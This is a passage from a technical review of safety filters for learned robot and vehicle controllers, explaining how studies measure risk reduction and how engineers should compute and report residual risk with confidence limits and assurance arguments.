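Engineers therefore simulate encounters between aircraft and count near mid-air collisions, which Chludzinski (1999) defined as a vertical separation of 100 feet or less at the closest point. Chludzinski compared each simulated encounter with the paths the aircraft would have flown without TCAS. A near collision that occurred with TCAS counted as unresolved if those paths also led to a near collision, and as induced if they did not. International safety objectives for these systems set separate upper limits for unresolved and induced collisions.

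*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) simulated 500,000 encounters between two aircraft, generated from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data containing 393,077 real encounters. Without TCAS, 0.30% of encounters in the model end in a near collision. The table gives the risk ratios as percentages.

| Encounter | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
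|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.61 | 1.59 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS but one pilot does not respond | 9.85 | 9.61 |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.45 | 12.29 |

The new version is slightly better in every row, but the pilots' response matters far more. If one pilot ignores the instructions, the ratio is six times as high.

Version 7.1 addressed two problems that had appeared in service. TCAS sometimes failed to reverse an instruction, for example from "climb" to "descend", when an encounter was getting worse. Espindle and colleagues link this fault to the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Some pilots also misunderstood the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed faster when they should have climbed more slowly. The new version replaces it with "Level off, level off". Where the upgrade changed the vertical distance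 between the aircraft, it increased the distance in 91% of cases and reduced it in 9%. The averages in the table don't show these reductions.

A simulation of two aircraft also misses conflicts with a third. A pilot who levels off to avoid one aircraft might come too close to another, especially near a busy airport. Espindle and colleagues therefore recreated real encounters near Boston, including the surrounding traffic. The change caused no additional instructions involving a third aircraft, but they could recreate only about a quarter of the encounters they had selected.

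The same system has higher risk ratios in a model of European airspace. In the US model, 60% to 75% of the aircraft in encounters are flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one, and TCAS estimates altitude less accurately when aircraft climb or descend. But encounters are seven times as frequent in the US model. It predicts a near collision about every 20,000 flight hours without TCAS, while the European model predicts one about every 155,000. Even if every US aircraft had TCAS and every pilot responded, the risk ratio of 1.59% would mean a near collision about every 1.3 million flight hours. The European model would give the same frequency with a ratio of 12%, so a lower risk ratio doesn't mean that the airspace is safer.

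### A robot arm and a bag of sweets

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, tested a filter for a hazard that is hard to describe with a formula. A robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They trained a world model on 1,300 recordings from the robot, including 150 in which it spilled sweets, and labelled the spills by hand. They then used reinforcement learning to approximate reachability analysis in the model's latent space, the compressed description it computes from camera images. The result is a switching filter with a learned backup controller.

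The nominal controller had learned from 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. The bag was sealed, but the seal was hidden from the controller. Nothing fell out, so the controller learned a movement that empties an open bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Nakamura and colleagues report this as a 63.6% reduction, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.36.

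The spills were also smaller with the filter. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet and the fourth involved 24% of the bag, whereas the unfiltered controller often spilled about 85%. A ratio that counts every spill equally doesn't reflect this reduction in size.

The same filter made no measurable difference to a better controller, which had learned from careful demonstrations. That controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter. Nakamura and colleagues take this as evidence that the filter does not interfere unnecessarily. The 63.6% therefore applies only to the filter combined with a controller that had learned a bad habit.

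The trial counted only runs in which the arm grasped the bag, so the spill counts would not show whether the filter made the arm miss more often.

Some runs went unfinished in a simulated task where the robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. From 50 starting positions, the unfiltered controller knocked a block over in 36% of runs and the filtered one in 20%, a risk ratio of 0.56. The filter also raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A competing learned filter, set to its stricter threshold, reduced violations to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs. A filter that never let the robot move would have a risk ratio of zero, so violation counts mean little without the completion rate.

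Nakamura and colleagues used a simulated car, for which they could compute the exact safe set, to find out how much of the unresolved risk comes from the backup controller. They started the car from 250 states in which a perfect controller would avoid the obstacle. A learned backup controller that received the car's exact state succeeded from 246, and one that relied on images succeeded from 240. Learning the backup controller therefore accounted for four failures, and using images added six.

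### Fewer failures during training

The largest improvement among the recent trials came during training, when the controller was still learning by trial and error. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which trains a controller and its filter together. Several networks predict the system's motion, and the method treats their disagreement as uncertainty. The filter is trained only on these predictions and learns to avoid both failures and states where the predictions are uncertain. The controller then explores with the filter on. As new data make the predictions more certain, the filter lets the controller explore further.

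Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated systems with ten random seeds each: a cart-pole that had to reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range, and Walker, a legged robot with 17 state variables. During training, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three other learning algorithms in the comparison, and at most one failure per seed on the cart-pole.

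This factor of 100 cannot be attributed to the filter alone, because the other algorithms also train their controllers differently. Infoprop-Dyna, the algorithm that Dyna-SAuR extends, has no safety mechanism and is the closest to an unfiltered baseline. It performed both tasks better than Dyna-SAuR but failed far more often during training.

The count also leaves out any failures during the earliest experience. Dyna-SAuR and Infoprop-Dyna started with a set of recorded data, and the other two algorithms practised for the same number of steps before the count began.

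Eisele and colleagues tested some parts of the method by removing them one at a time. On the cart-pole, failures increased when the filter no longer started extra practice runs from simulated runs that had failed or earned a high reward. They attribute the increase mainly to no longer using the failed runs.

### Quadrotor tests without an unfiltered baseline

Some trials test whether a filter works but don't measure how much it improves safety. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* reports two such trials, both flights of a real quadrotor. The filter combined up to 400 nearby obstacle points into one barrier function and corrected the commands 100 times a second. The constraint required the quadrotor to stay at least 0.5 m from every point.

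In the first flight, the quadrotor received a constant command to fly forward at 1 m/s through a cluttered hallway. It flew around some obstacles and over another, then hovered at a dead end. The barrier function fell slightly below zero a few times, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing sensor data. In the second flight, an operator in a forest deliberately tried to crash the quadrotor into trees and the ground. There was a light wind, and the barrier function often fell below zero. Even so, the quadrotor stayed clear of every obstacle point in both flights.

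The flights therefore contained excursions but no violations. The barrier function depends on the quadrotor's motion as well as its distance from the obstacles, so it can be negative while the quadrotor is still more than 0.5 m away. An unfiltered quadrotor would probably have crashed under the same commands, but nobody flew one for comparison, and two flights are too few to estimate a violation rate.

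*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) compared five filters in a simulation of a quadrotor flying to a goal past a spherical obstacle. The quadrotor's motion and the strength of its actuators differed from the model. It hit the obstacle when using either of two filters that made no allowance for these differences. Two other filters adapted to them during flight and kept the quadrotor clear of the obstacle, although its path oscillated.

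The fifth filter, the paper's own, applies the safety condition to a reference model whose dynamics are known. An adaptive controller then makes the real quadrotor follow the reference model. The filter adds a margin for the difference between the two, and part of this margin shrinks as the quadrotor follows more closely. With this filter, the quadrotor avoided the obstacle on a smoother path.

These results confirm that model error can cause an ordinary barrier-function filter to fail. They come from a single scenario without an unfiltered run, so they don't show how often each filter would fail or how much it would reduce collisions.

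### Five filters that differ only in their random seed

Two filters trained the same way can perform very differently. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (November 2025), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained five filters with identical settings except for the random seed that determined the networks' initial parameters. In their simulation, a car has to overtake a slower car without leaving the road or hitting an oncoming one. The nominal controller drives straight ahead at a steady speed and ignores the other cars.

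Each filter has a network that estimates how safe the car will be if the backup controller takes over. To measure how much each network overestimated safety, Tabbara and colleagues ran the backup controller from 10,000 states and compared the results with the network's estimates. They then used conformal prediction to calculate a correction $q$ for a miss rate of 6%. A filter switches to its backup controller when the estimate minus $q$ is zero or less.

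They also combined the five filters into an ensemble, which passes the nominal command if at least one of the five corrected estimates is positive and otherwise switches to the backup controller with the highest corrected estimate. In one version the ensemble chooses again at every step, and in the other it keeps its first choice until the nominal controller is safe again. The table gives the results of 50 runs for each setting.

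| Filter | Correction $q$ | Runs with a violation | Violation rate (%) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 | 46 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 4 | 8 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 11 | 22 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 | 6 | 0.13 |
| Ensemble, new choice at every step | – | 2 | 4 | 0.09 |
| Ensemble, first choice kept | – | 3 | 6 | 0.13 |

All five filters reduced violations, but filter 2 had the most, eleven times as many as filter 3. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to filter 2's excessive caution. A filter with a large correction calls the backup controller while the other cars are still far away. The backup controller had trained mainly in states where danger was imminent, so its commands in these unfamiliar states could be unpredictable and sometimes unsafe.

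The table fits this explanation, since violations increase with $q$ across all five filters. But $q$ also measures how far the backup controller falls short of the network's estimate, so a large $q$ may only indicate a poor network or backup controller, which would cause violations even if the filter rarely used it. Comparing individual runs would help to decide between the two explanations. If caution causes violations, some of the 11 should be induced, meaning that they occurred in runs the nominal controller would have completed safely. The published totals allow any number of induced violations from 0 to 11.

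Tabbara and colleagues also varied the permitted miss rate, which changes $q$ for the same network. Violations did not fall steadily as the filters became more cautious. The researchers say the likely reasons are that the backup controllers encountered unfamiliar states and that 50 runs is a small sample.

The ensemble's violation rate was lower than the filters' average of about 8%, but not lower than the best filter's. The ensemble uses the highest of five estimates, so the selection bias described earlier applies. If each corrected estimate is too high 6% of the time, at least one of the five could be too high up to 30% of the time. The ensemble's advantage is that an engineer doesn't need to know in advance which filter is bad. When Tabbara and colleagues combined only filters 1 and 2, the violation rate was 12%, between the two filters' individual rates.

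The correction $q$ does not guarantee a safe run. Its 94% coverage applies to a single state, and the correction itself changes which states the car visits, so the calibration data may no longer be representative. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a verification step that tests the finished filter on complete runs. They draw $N$ starting states independently from the distribution expected in use and count the runs $k$ that contain a violation. Conformal prediction then describes the probability that a new run will be safe by the distribution

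$$\text{Beta}(N-k,\; k+1)$$

which has a mean of $(N-k)/(N+1)$. With 2 violations in 50 runs, the mean is 94.1% and the standard deviation 3.3 percentage points. With 20 violations in 500 runs, the mean is 95.8% and the standard deviation 0.9 points. The extra runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't make the car any safer.

This step works even if the networks are inaccurate, because it uses only the outcomes of the runs. But the test conditions must match the conditions of actual use. In the simulation, the other two cars keep a constant speed, so the result does not cover a driver who brakes suddenly. An engineer who chooses filter 3 because it had only one violation should test it on new runs, since the lowest of five counts is probably partly due to luck.

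### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Dyna-SAuR's hundredfold reduction in failures doesn't show that it has a better filter than the robot arm, which had a 63.6% reduction. The Dyna-SAuR figure comes from comparing different learning algorithms during training, while the robot arm figure comes from comparing a finished controller with and without a filter. What counts as a failure also varies, and may be a fallen robot in one study and a single dropped sweet in another.

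Studies also measure violations in different units. Tabbara and colleagues count runs with at least one violation, while the results of the Koopman and safety-layer trials described earlier are in time steps. Suppose an unfiltered robot exceeds its speed limit for 100 of the 1,000 steps in every run, and a filter reduces this to one step per run. The filter has removed 99% of the violating time steps, but the number of runs with a violation is unchanged because every run still has one.

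Even with the same machine and the same unit, which of two filters is safer can depend on the controller. Compare the filter from the first example, which misses 10% of violations and causes violations in 4 of every 900 runs that would otherwise be safe, with a filter that misses 30% but never causes any. If the nominal controller has violations in 10% of runs, the risk ratios are 0.14 and 0.30, so the first filter is better. If it has violations in only 1% of runs, the ratios are 0.54 and 0.30, so the second is better. Engineers choosing between them have to test both with the controller they intend to use.

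## How the remaining risk is reported

Several of the trials described so far ended without a violation. The observed violation rate in those runs was 0%, but anyone who wants to use the machine needs to know how high the rate could be in future runs.

### What zero violations can show

Suppose a filtered machine has a violation in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent. The probability of $n$ runs without a violation is then $(1-p)^n$. A trial of 50 runs without a violation is strong evidence against a rate of 10%, because the chance of that result would be only 0.5%, but it is only weak evidence against a rate of 2%, where the chance would be 36%.

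The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 50$ this limit is 5.8%, so at 95% confidence, 50 clean runs are compatible with about one violation in every 17 runs. For large $n$ the limit is close to $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean runs. The 95% applies to the method, which has at most a 5% chance of producing a limit below the true violation rate, whatever that rate is. The Beta distribution that Tabbara and colleagues use for complete runs gives the same limit when there are no violations.

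If violations occur, the limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 5%. The table shows how quickly the limit falls as the number of runs increases.

| Independent runs | Limit with no violation (%) | Limit with one violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 66 |
| 10 | 26 | 39 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The best of Tabbara and colleagues' five filters had one violation in 50 runs, so its true violation rate could be as high as 9.1%. For two flights without a violation, like those of the quadrotor in the hallway and the forest, the formula gives an upper limit of 78%.

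Testing alone can't show that a system meets the failure rates engineers expect of the most critical equipment. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), current methods for safety-critical software can keep the failure rates of critical subsystems below one in a billion. Showing a rate that low by testing would take about 3 billion runs without a failure. By comparison, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

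### Which runs are independent

Fifty runs of 1,000 time steps each contain 50,000 steps. With $n = 50{,}000$, the formula gives a limit of 0.006% per step, which looks much better than 5.8% per run. If the steps were independent, the two limits would be equivalent, because a run of 1,000 steps would still have up to a 5.8% chance of a violation.

In practice, neighbouring steps are not independent, so the limit per step can be badly wrong. Suppose a sensor fault causes a violation at every step in 5% of runs. Then 5% of all time steps are violations, but a trial of 50 runs still has an 8% chance of containing no faulty run. In that case, the engineer would report a limit of 0.006% when the true rate is about 800 times higher.

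Many studies train the same system five or ten times with different random seeds, and each seed produces a different controller or filter. If ten of these systems all pass a test, up to 26% of the systems the training method produces could still fail it, at 95% confidence. This figure describes the training method, but the customer receives only one system. Tabbara and colleagues' results showed that filters trained with different seeds can differ a lot, so engineers have to test the system they intend to use.

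They can do this in simulation by keeping the trained system fixed and using seeds to vary the starting positions and disturbances. These runs are independent, so the formula is valid for the violation rate in that simulator. But all the runs share the simulator's errors. If the simulated car's brakes always deliver 5 m/s², 3,000 clean runs don't test braking on a wet road, and neither would more runs with new seeds.

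Tests on a real machine can share conditions too. Fifty approaches to an obstacle on one dry afternoon cover many starting positions but only one road condition. If engineers spread 50 approaches over ten days without a violation, and the weather affects the results, a cautious analyst would count ten days without a violation, which gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of days with one.

### What a violation rate leaves out

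A filter that never had to act during a trial has not been tested. Suppose all 50 runs in a trial were clean, but the learned controller behaved well on its own in 46 of them and the filter changed a command in only four. The trial then tested the filter four times, and the upper limit on its failure rate when it has to intervene is 53%. At the other extreme, if a filter intervenes at every step, as Goodall and Belardinelli's did on Hopper, the trial tests only the backup controller. A report therefore needs to give the number of runs in which the filter intervened and the share of time it spent intervening.

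A report of the remaining risk also needs to include the number of steps in which the filter found no solution or used slack. Collision counts alone would not reveal that a filter often ran out of safe commands and avoided collisions by luck.

A violation rate also does not measure severity, since a collision at 6 m/s counts the same as one at 0.6 m/s but has 100 times the kinetic energy.

When there are no violations, the depth and duration of excursions show how close the machine came to one. Suppose two cars each complete 50 runs without a collision. One always stops at least 0.4 m from the obstacle, while the other stops within 2 cm of it five times. The formula gives both cars a limit of 5.8%, but a slightly longer sensor delay would probably make only the second car collide. The distances show which car needs attention, but an engineer can't turn them into a failure rate without assuming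 something about their distribution.

The rate also depends heavily on the test conditions. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) tested a filter and a learned controller on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal without falling or hitting an obstacle or a wall. On the maps used in training, the robot failed in 0.3% of runs with the filter on and 4.9% without it. They then tried three new maps with the filter on.

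| Map | Difference from the training maps | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low shift | More obstacles, start and goal reversed | 1.2 |
| Medium shift | Narrower passages | 11.4 |
| High shift | New obstacle shapes and sizes, tighter gaps | 38.6 |

A single average failure rate would depend on how often each map occurs. If 97% of runs were on the low-shift map and 3% on the high-shift map, the overall failure rate would be 2.3%, and half of the failures would come from the high-shift map.

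Cinun and Hu give the low-shift failure rate as 1.2 ± 2.2%. The 2.2% is the standard deviation across 25 batches of runs, not a confidence limit. There were six failures in the 500 runs on that map, which gives a 95% upper limit of 2.4%.

The National Academies recommend dividing the intended conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and measuring the error rate in each. Learning methods usually minimise the average error, which can reduce accuracy in rare situations to improve it in common ones. Separate rates would show this, and engineers can require lower rates where errors would do more harm. This requires more testing. Ten scenarios, each with a limit of 0.1%, need about 30,000 error-free runs in total.

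### When an adversary chooses the conditions

The confidence limit assumes that future runs resemble the tests. An adversary can choose conditions that the tests rarely or never included. Suppose a network overestimates the distance to an obstacle only when the obstacle has a certain pattern of stickers on it. Such a pattern might appear by chance on one approach in a million, so 3,000 test runs would almost certainly miss it. Someone who knows the pattern can put it on every obstacle, raising the failure rate from one in a million to nearly 100%.

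Attacks like this are realistic for learned perception. The National Academies show an image of a school bus that a network classified as an ostrich after a change too small for a person to see. They also note that researchers have used stickers to fool vision systems in the real world. They reported in 2025 that networks could not correctly classify much more than 70% of images under attack on one established benchmark.

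Engineers therefore have to test for attacks separately. The National Academies suggest that the verification team prepare its own adversarial test data and also use optimisation to search for attacks. If the search finds none, the formula for clean runs still doesn't apply, because the attempts are not random samples of what an adversary might do, and a better search might find an attack immediately.

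A worst-case theorem covers an attacker as long as everything the attacker can do stays within the assumed bounds. If a proof allows for any distance error up to 0.5 m, it holds whether chance or an attacker causes the error. A probabilistic guarantee does not cover an attacker in this way, because the attacker changes the probabilities it is based on.

### The scope of SAFTER's theorem

SAFTER (October 2026) also includes a safety theorem, and its appendix "Guarantee scope" describes what the theorem covers. The appendix helps explain how a robot could fail in 38.6% of runs despite the theorem.

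The filter scans the surroundings with 120 laser beams and treats each reflection as a point to avoid. Ten times a second, it predicts the robot's path under a backup manoeuvre in which the speed commands decay to zero. It checks this path at 20 instants, 0.2 seconds apart, and combines all the conditions into one barrier function. It then makes the smallest correction to the robot's command that satisfies the barrier condition.

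The theorem applies to a simplified model in which the robot follows its speed commands exactly. It assumes that the robot starts in the safe set, that the backup manoeuvre keeps the robot safe once it reaches a terminal set, and that a solution exists whenever the filter needs one. If the filter enforces its condition continuously, the modelled robot never hits a measured obstacle point, and its commands stay within their limits. The predicted backup path is also safe at the 20 instants and ends in the terminal set.

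The appendix lists two sampling gaps that the theorem does not cover. The filter checks neither the backup path between the 20 instants nor the robot's actual motion between updates. At its top commanded speed of 2 m/s, the robot moves 20 cm between updates. The program also clips the final command to its limits, after which the theorem no longer guarantees that the command satisfies the barrier condition.

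Cinun and Hu then list what they do not certify: errors in how the whole body follows the commands, obstacles that the laser can't see, moving obstacles missing from the model, and arbitrary sensor noise. The first of these matters a lot because, with the parameters in their table, the modelled backup manoeuvre gives a robot moving at 2 m/s an initial deceleration of 16 m/s². On a flat floor, this would require a friction coefficient of 1.6, about twice that of a car tyre on dry asphalt, so a real robot will take longer to stop than the filter predicts.

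The appendix is a good model because readers can check each exclusion against their intended use. The theorem clearly does not cover a warehouse with moving forklifts, for example. But the paper does not break down the failures by cause, so it is unclear which exclusions led to the 38.6%. For the real robot, it gives only success rates of 73.3% and 76.7% on two maps, with 30 trials on each. The eight unsuccessful trials on the first map may have been collisions or timeouts. At 95% confidence, the rate of unsuccessful trials on that map could be as high as 43%.

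A measured rate is hard to apply to another machine without a theorem. Dalal and colleagues reported zero violations but gave no safety theorem whose premises a reader could check for a new task, and Zhang and colleagues later found violations when they tested the same layer. An engineer can use Wabersich and Zeilinger's recovery theorem to identify the conditions that must hold, but can't tell how often they will hold on a particular machine without a measured rate.

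### Three levels of safety

A report should also state how strong a claim the theorem supports. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. At Level III, the strongest, every constraint holds at every time step. At Level II, each constraint holds at each time step with at least a stated probability. At Level I, the method only encourages safety, for instance by penalising violations, allowing slack or limiting the expected total violation.

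One system can combine several levels. Brunke and colleagues note that limits on commands are typically hard constraints, while limits on the state may be soft. For example, a barrier-function filter with slack relaxes only the barrier condition.

The levels rank claims, and a method with a weaker claim can have better results. The Lagrangian method belongs to Level I because it only adjusts a penalty, but on the simulated robot Walker it had far fewer violations than the Koopman filter. Many of the filter's steps needed slack, and its theorem didn't cover those steps.

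The safety level can also be lower for the real robot than for the model. SAFTER's theorem is a Level III result for the simplified robot. It doesn't prove that the real robot is safe, either with certainty or with a given probability, so on this scale the filter only encourages safety there. Reporting "Level III" without naming the system would be misleading.

### Acceptable risk in functional safety

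Industry has its own standards for residual risk. IEC 61508 is the most general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. ISO 26262 adapts it to faults in road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system can't cope with a situation. It would apply to a car that crashes because the road was more slippery than the designer of its safety filter assumed.

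The standards define risk as a combination of the severity of harm and its probability, and none requires zero risk. The National Academies describe a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. They note that this level differs between, for example, commercial and military flights. Engineers rate the reliability a safety function needs on a scale of safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. Traffic lights might need level 1, and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4.

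Hess and colleagues write the acceptance criterion, the highest permitted rate of severe harm, as a product of four factors:

$$A_H = P_{S|C} \cdot P_{C|E} \cdot P_{E|HB} \cdot R_{HB}$$

$R_{HB}$ is how often the system behaves hazardously, for example by failing to react to an obstacle. $P_{E|HB}$ is the probability that this leads to a critical event, such as a collision course. $P_{C|E}$ is the probability that the system can't control the event, and $P_{S|C}$ is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

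Suppose a learned controller fails to react once in 100 hours, one such failure in ten puts the car on a collision course, and one collision in ten injures somebody severely. Without a filter, nothing else prevents the collision, so $P_{C|E} = 1$ and the rate of severe injuries is

$$0.1 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per hour}$$

or one in 10,000 hours. If the regulator accepts one in 10 million hours, the filter has to reduce $P_{C|E}$ to 0.001. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 critical events without a failure. After only 50 such events, the upper limit on the injury rate would be about one in 170,000 hours.

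Hess and colleagues argue that a safety filter mainly reduces $P_{C|E}$. An ideal filter sets it to zero, so the whole product is zero however badly the learned controller behaves. Such a filter requires complete knowledge of the possible states, commands and disturbances, accurate measurements and a certified safe set.

Later in the paper, they concede that this is an idealisation. Disturbances may be partly unknown or change over time, sensors are noisy, and obstacles can be hidden from view. In practice, they write, $P_{C|E}$ "can only be reduced". They add that certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the learned controller.

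When $P_{C|E}$ is above zero, the other factors also affect the rate of injuries. Halving the number of times the controller fails to react halves that rate, so the quality of the controller still matters with a filter in place. The filter can also reduce $P_{S|C}$. The car with weak brakes on the wet road still hit the obstacle, but at 2.7 m/s instead of 6 m/s.

The product leaves out violations that the filter itself causes, because it begins with hazardous behaviour by the controller. For example, a lorry could hit the car from behind after the filter brakes hard for a shadow, even though the controller had not behaved hazardously. Engineers have to treat unnecessary braking as a separate hazard with its own four factors and add the two rates.

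### A worked report

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) recommends an assurance argument for systems with learned components. This document breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims, until evidence can confirm each one directly. Outside assessors will need such documents from 20 January 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation starts requiring an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". Locherer and colleagues point out that the regulation does not define this term.

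The following example uses the braking car, with invented test results but real calculations. The car has a switching filter with the barrier function $h = d - 1 - v^2/8$, which assumes braking of 4 m/s² and keeps a margin of 1 m. The filter checks the estimated $h$ every 0.01 seconds and, once it is zero or less, brakes fully until the car has stopped.

By the theorem, the car stops before reaching a stationary obstacle ahead if all the premises in the table hold. In the worst case, the distance error uses up 0.30 m of the margin. The car travels another 0.18 m before the brakes act, and the speed error and any acceleration during the delay add 0.38 m to the stopping distance. The total is 0.86 m, so at least 0.14 m of the margin remains.

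| Premise | Evidence | 95% limit on failures per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated $h$ is positive at the start, speed is at most 6 m/s and acceleration at most 5 m/s² | The software checks $h$ before handing over control, and a separate device limits speed and acceleration | Not estimated |
| Distance error is at most 0.3 m and speed error at most 0.1 m/s | No larger error on 3,000 independent approaches | 0.1% |
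| Brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² within 0.02 seconds | No weaker or slower stop in 600 independent emergency stops | 0.5% |
| The filter checks every 0.01 seconds | Proof of the longest computing time on the car's computer | Not estimated |
| Full braking is always available | Inspection of the design: no other program can override the brake command | Not estimated |
| A stationary obstacle ahead is the only hazard | None | Unknown |

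The two estimated limits add up to 0.6% per approach. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. This 0.6% covers only collisions caused by estimation errors or weak brakes. The report should not present it as the total risk, because no evidence supports the last premise, which is false wherever a lorry may follow closely.

The measured results belong in a separate part of the report. In 1,000 independent approaches with soft dummy obstacles, the filtered car had no collisions, which gives an upper limit of 0.30% on the collision rate per approach. The filter intervened on 400 of these approaches, so the upper limit on its failure rate when it intervenes is 0.75%. In 1,000 comparable approaches without the filter, the car hit the obstacle 60 times. With the filter, the deepest excursion was 0.6 m, the longest lasted 1.4 seconds, and the car always stopped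 at least 0.4 m from the obstacle. All tests took place in daylight on dry or wet asphalt, and nobody tried to deceive the sensors.

In this example, the direct test gives a tighter limit on the risk than the premises do. But engineers can improve the evidence for the premises more easily, because an emergency stop needs no obstacle. With 3,000 clean stops instead of 600, the sum falls from 0.6% to 0.2%. The evidence about the brakes also remains valid if the company replaces the learned controller, since the theorem holds for any nominal controller within the speed and acceleration limits. The 1,000 clean approaches apply only to the old controller. The distance measurements are only partly valid for a new controller, because it may take the car to places where the sensors perform worse.

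The report also has to state the conditions in which the car may operate, which the standards call the operational design domain. The standards require the system to detect when it is leaving this domain and to bring itself to a safe state. Excluding ice from the domain helps only if the car can detect ice. The National Academies warn that such a detector makes errors of its own if it relies on learned components, and that some assumptions behind those components can't be checked before the system is in use.

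Locherer and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the claims throughout the system's life. Their example is a person detector that raises an alarm after missing a person in five successive images. The braking car can similarly log the deceleration of every emergency stop. If the deceleration is below 4 m/s² in significantly more than 0.5% of stops, the claim about the brakes is wrong, and the engineers have to find the cause and revise the report.
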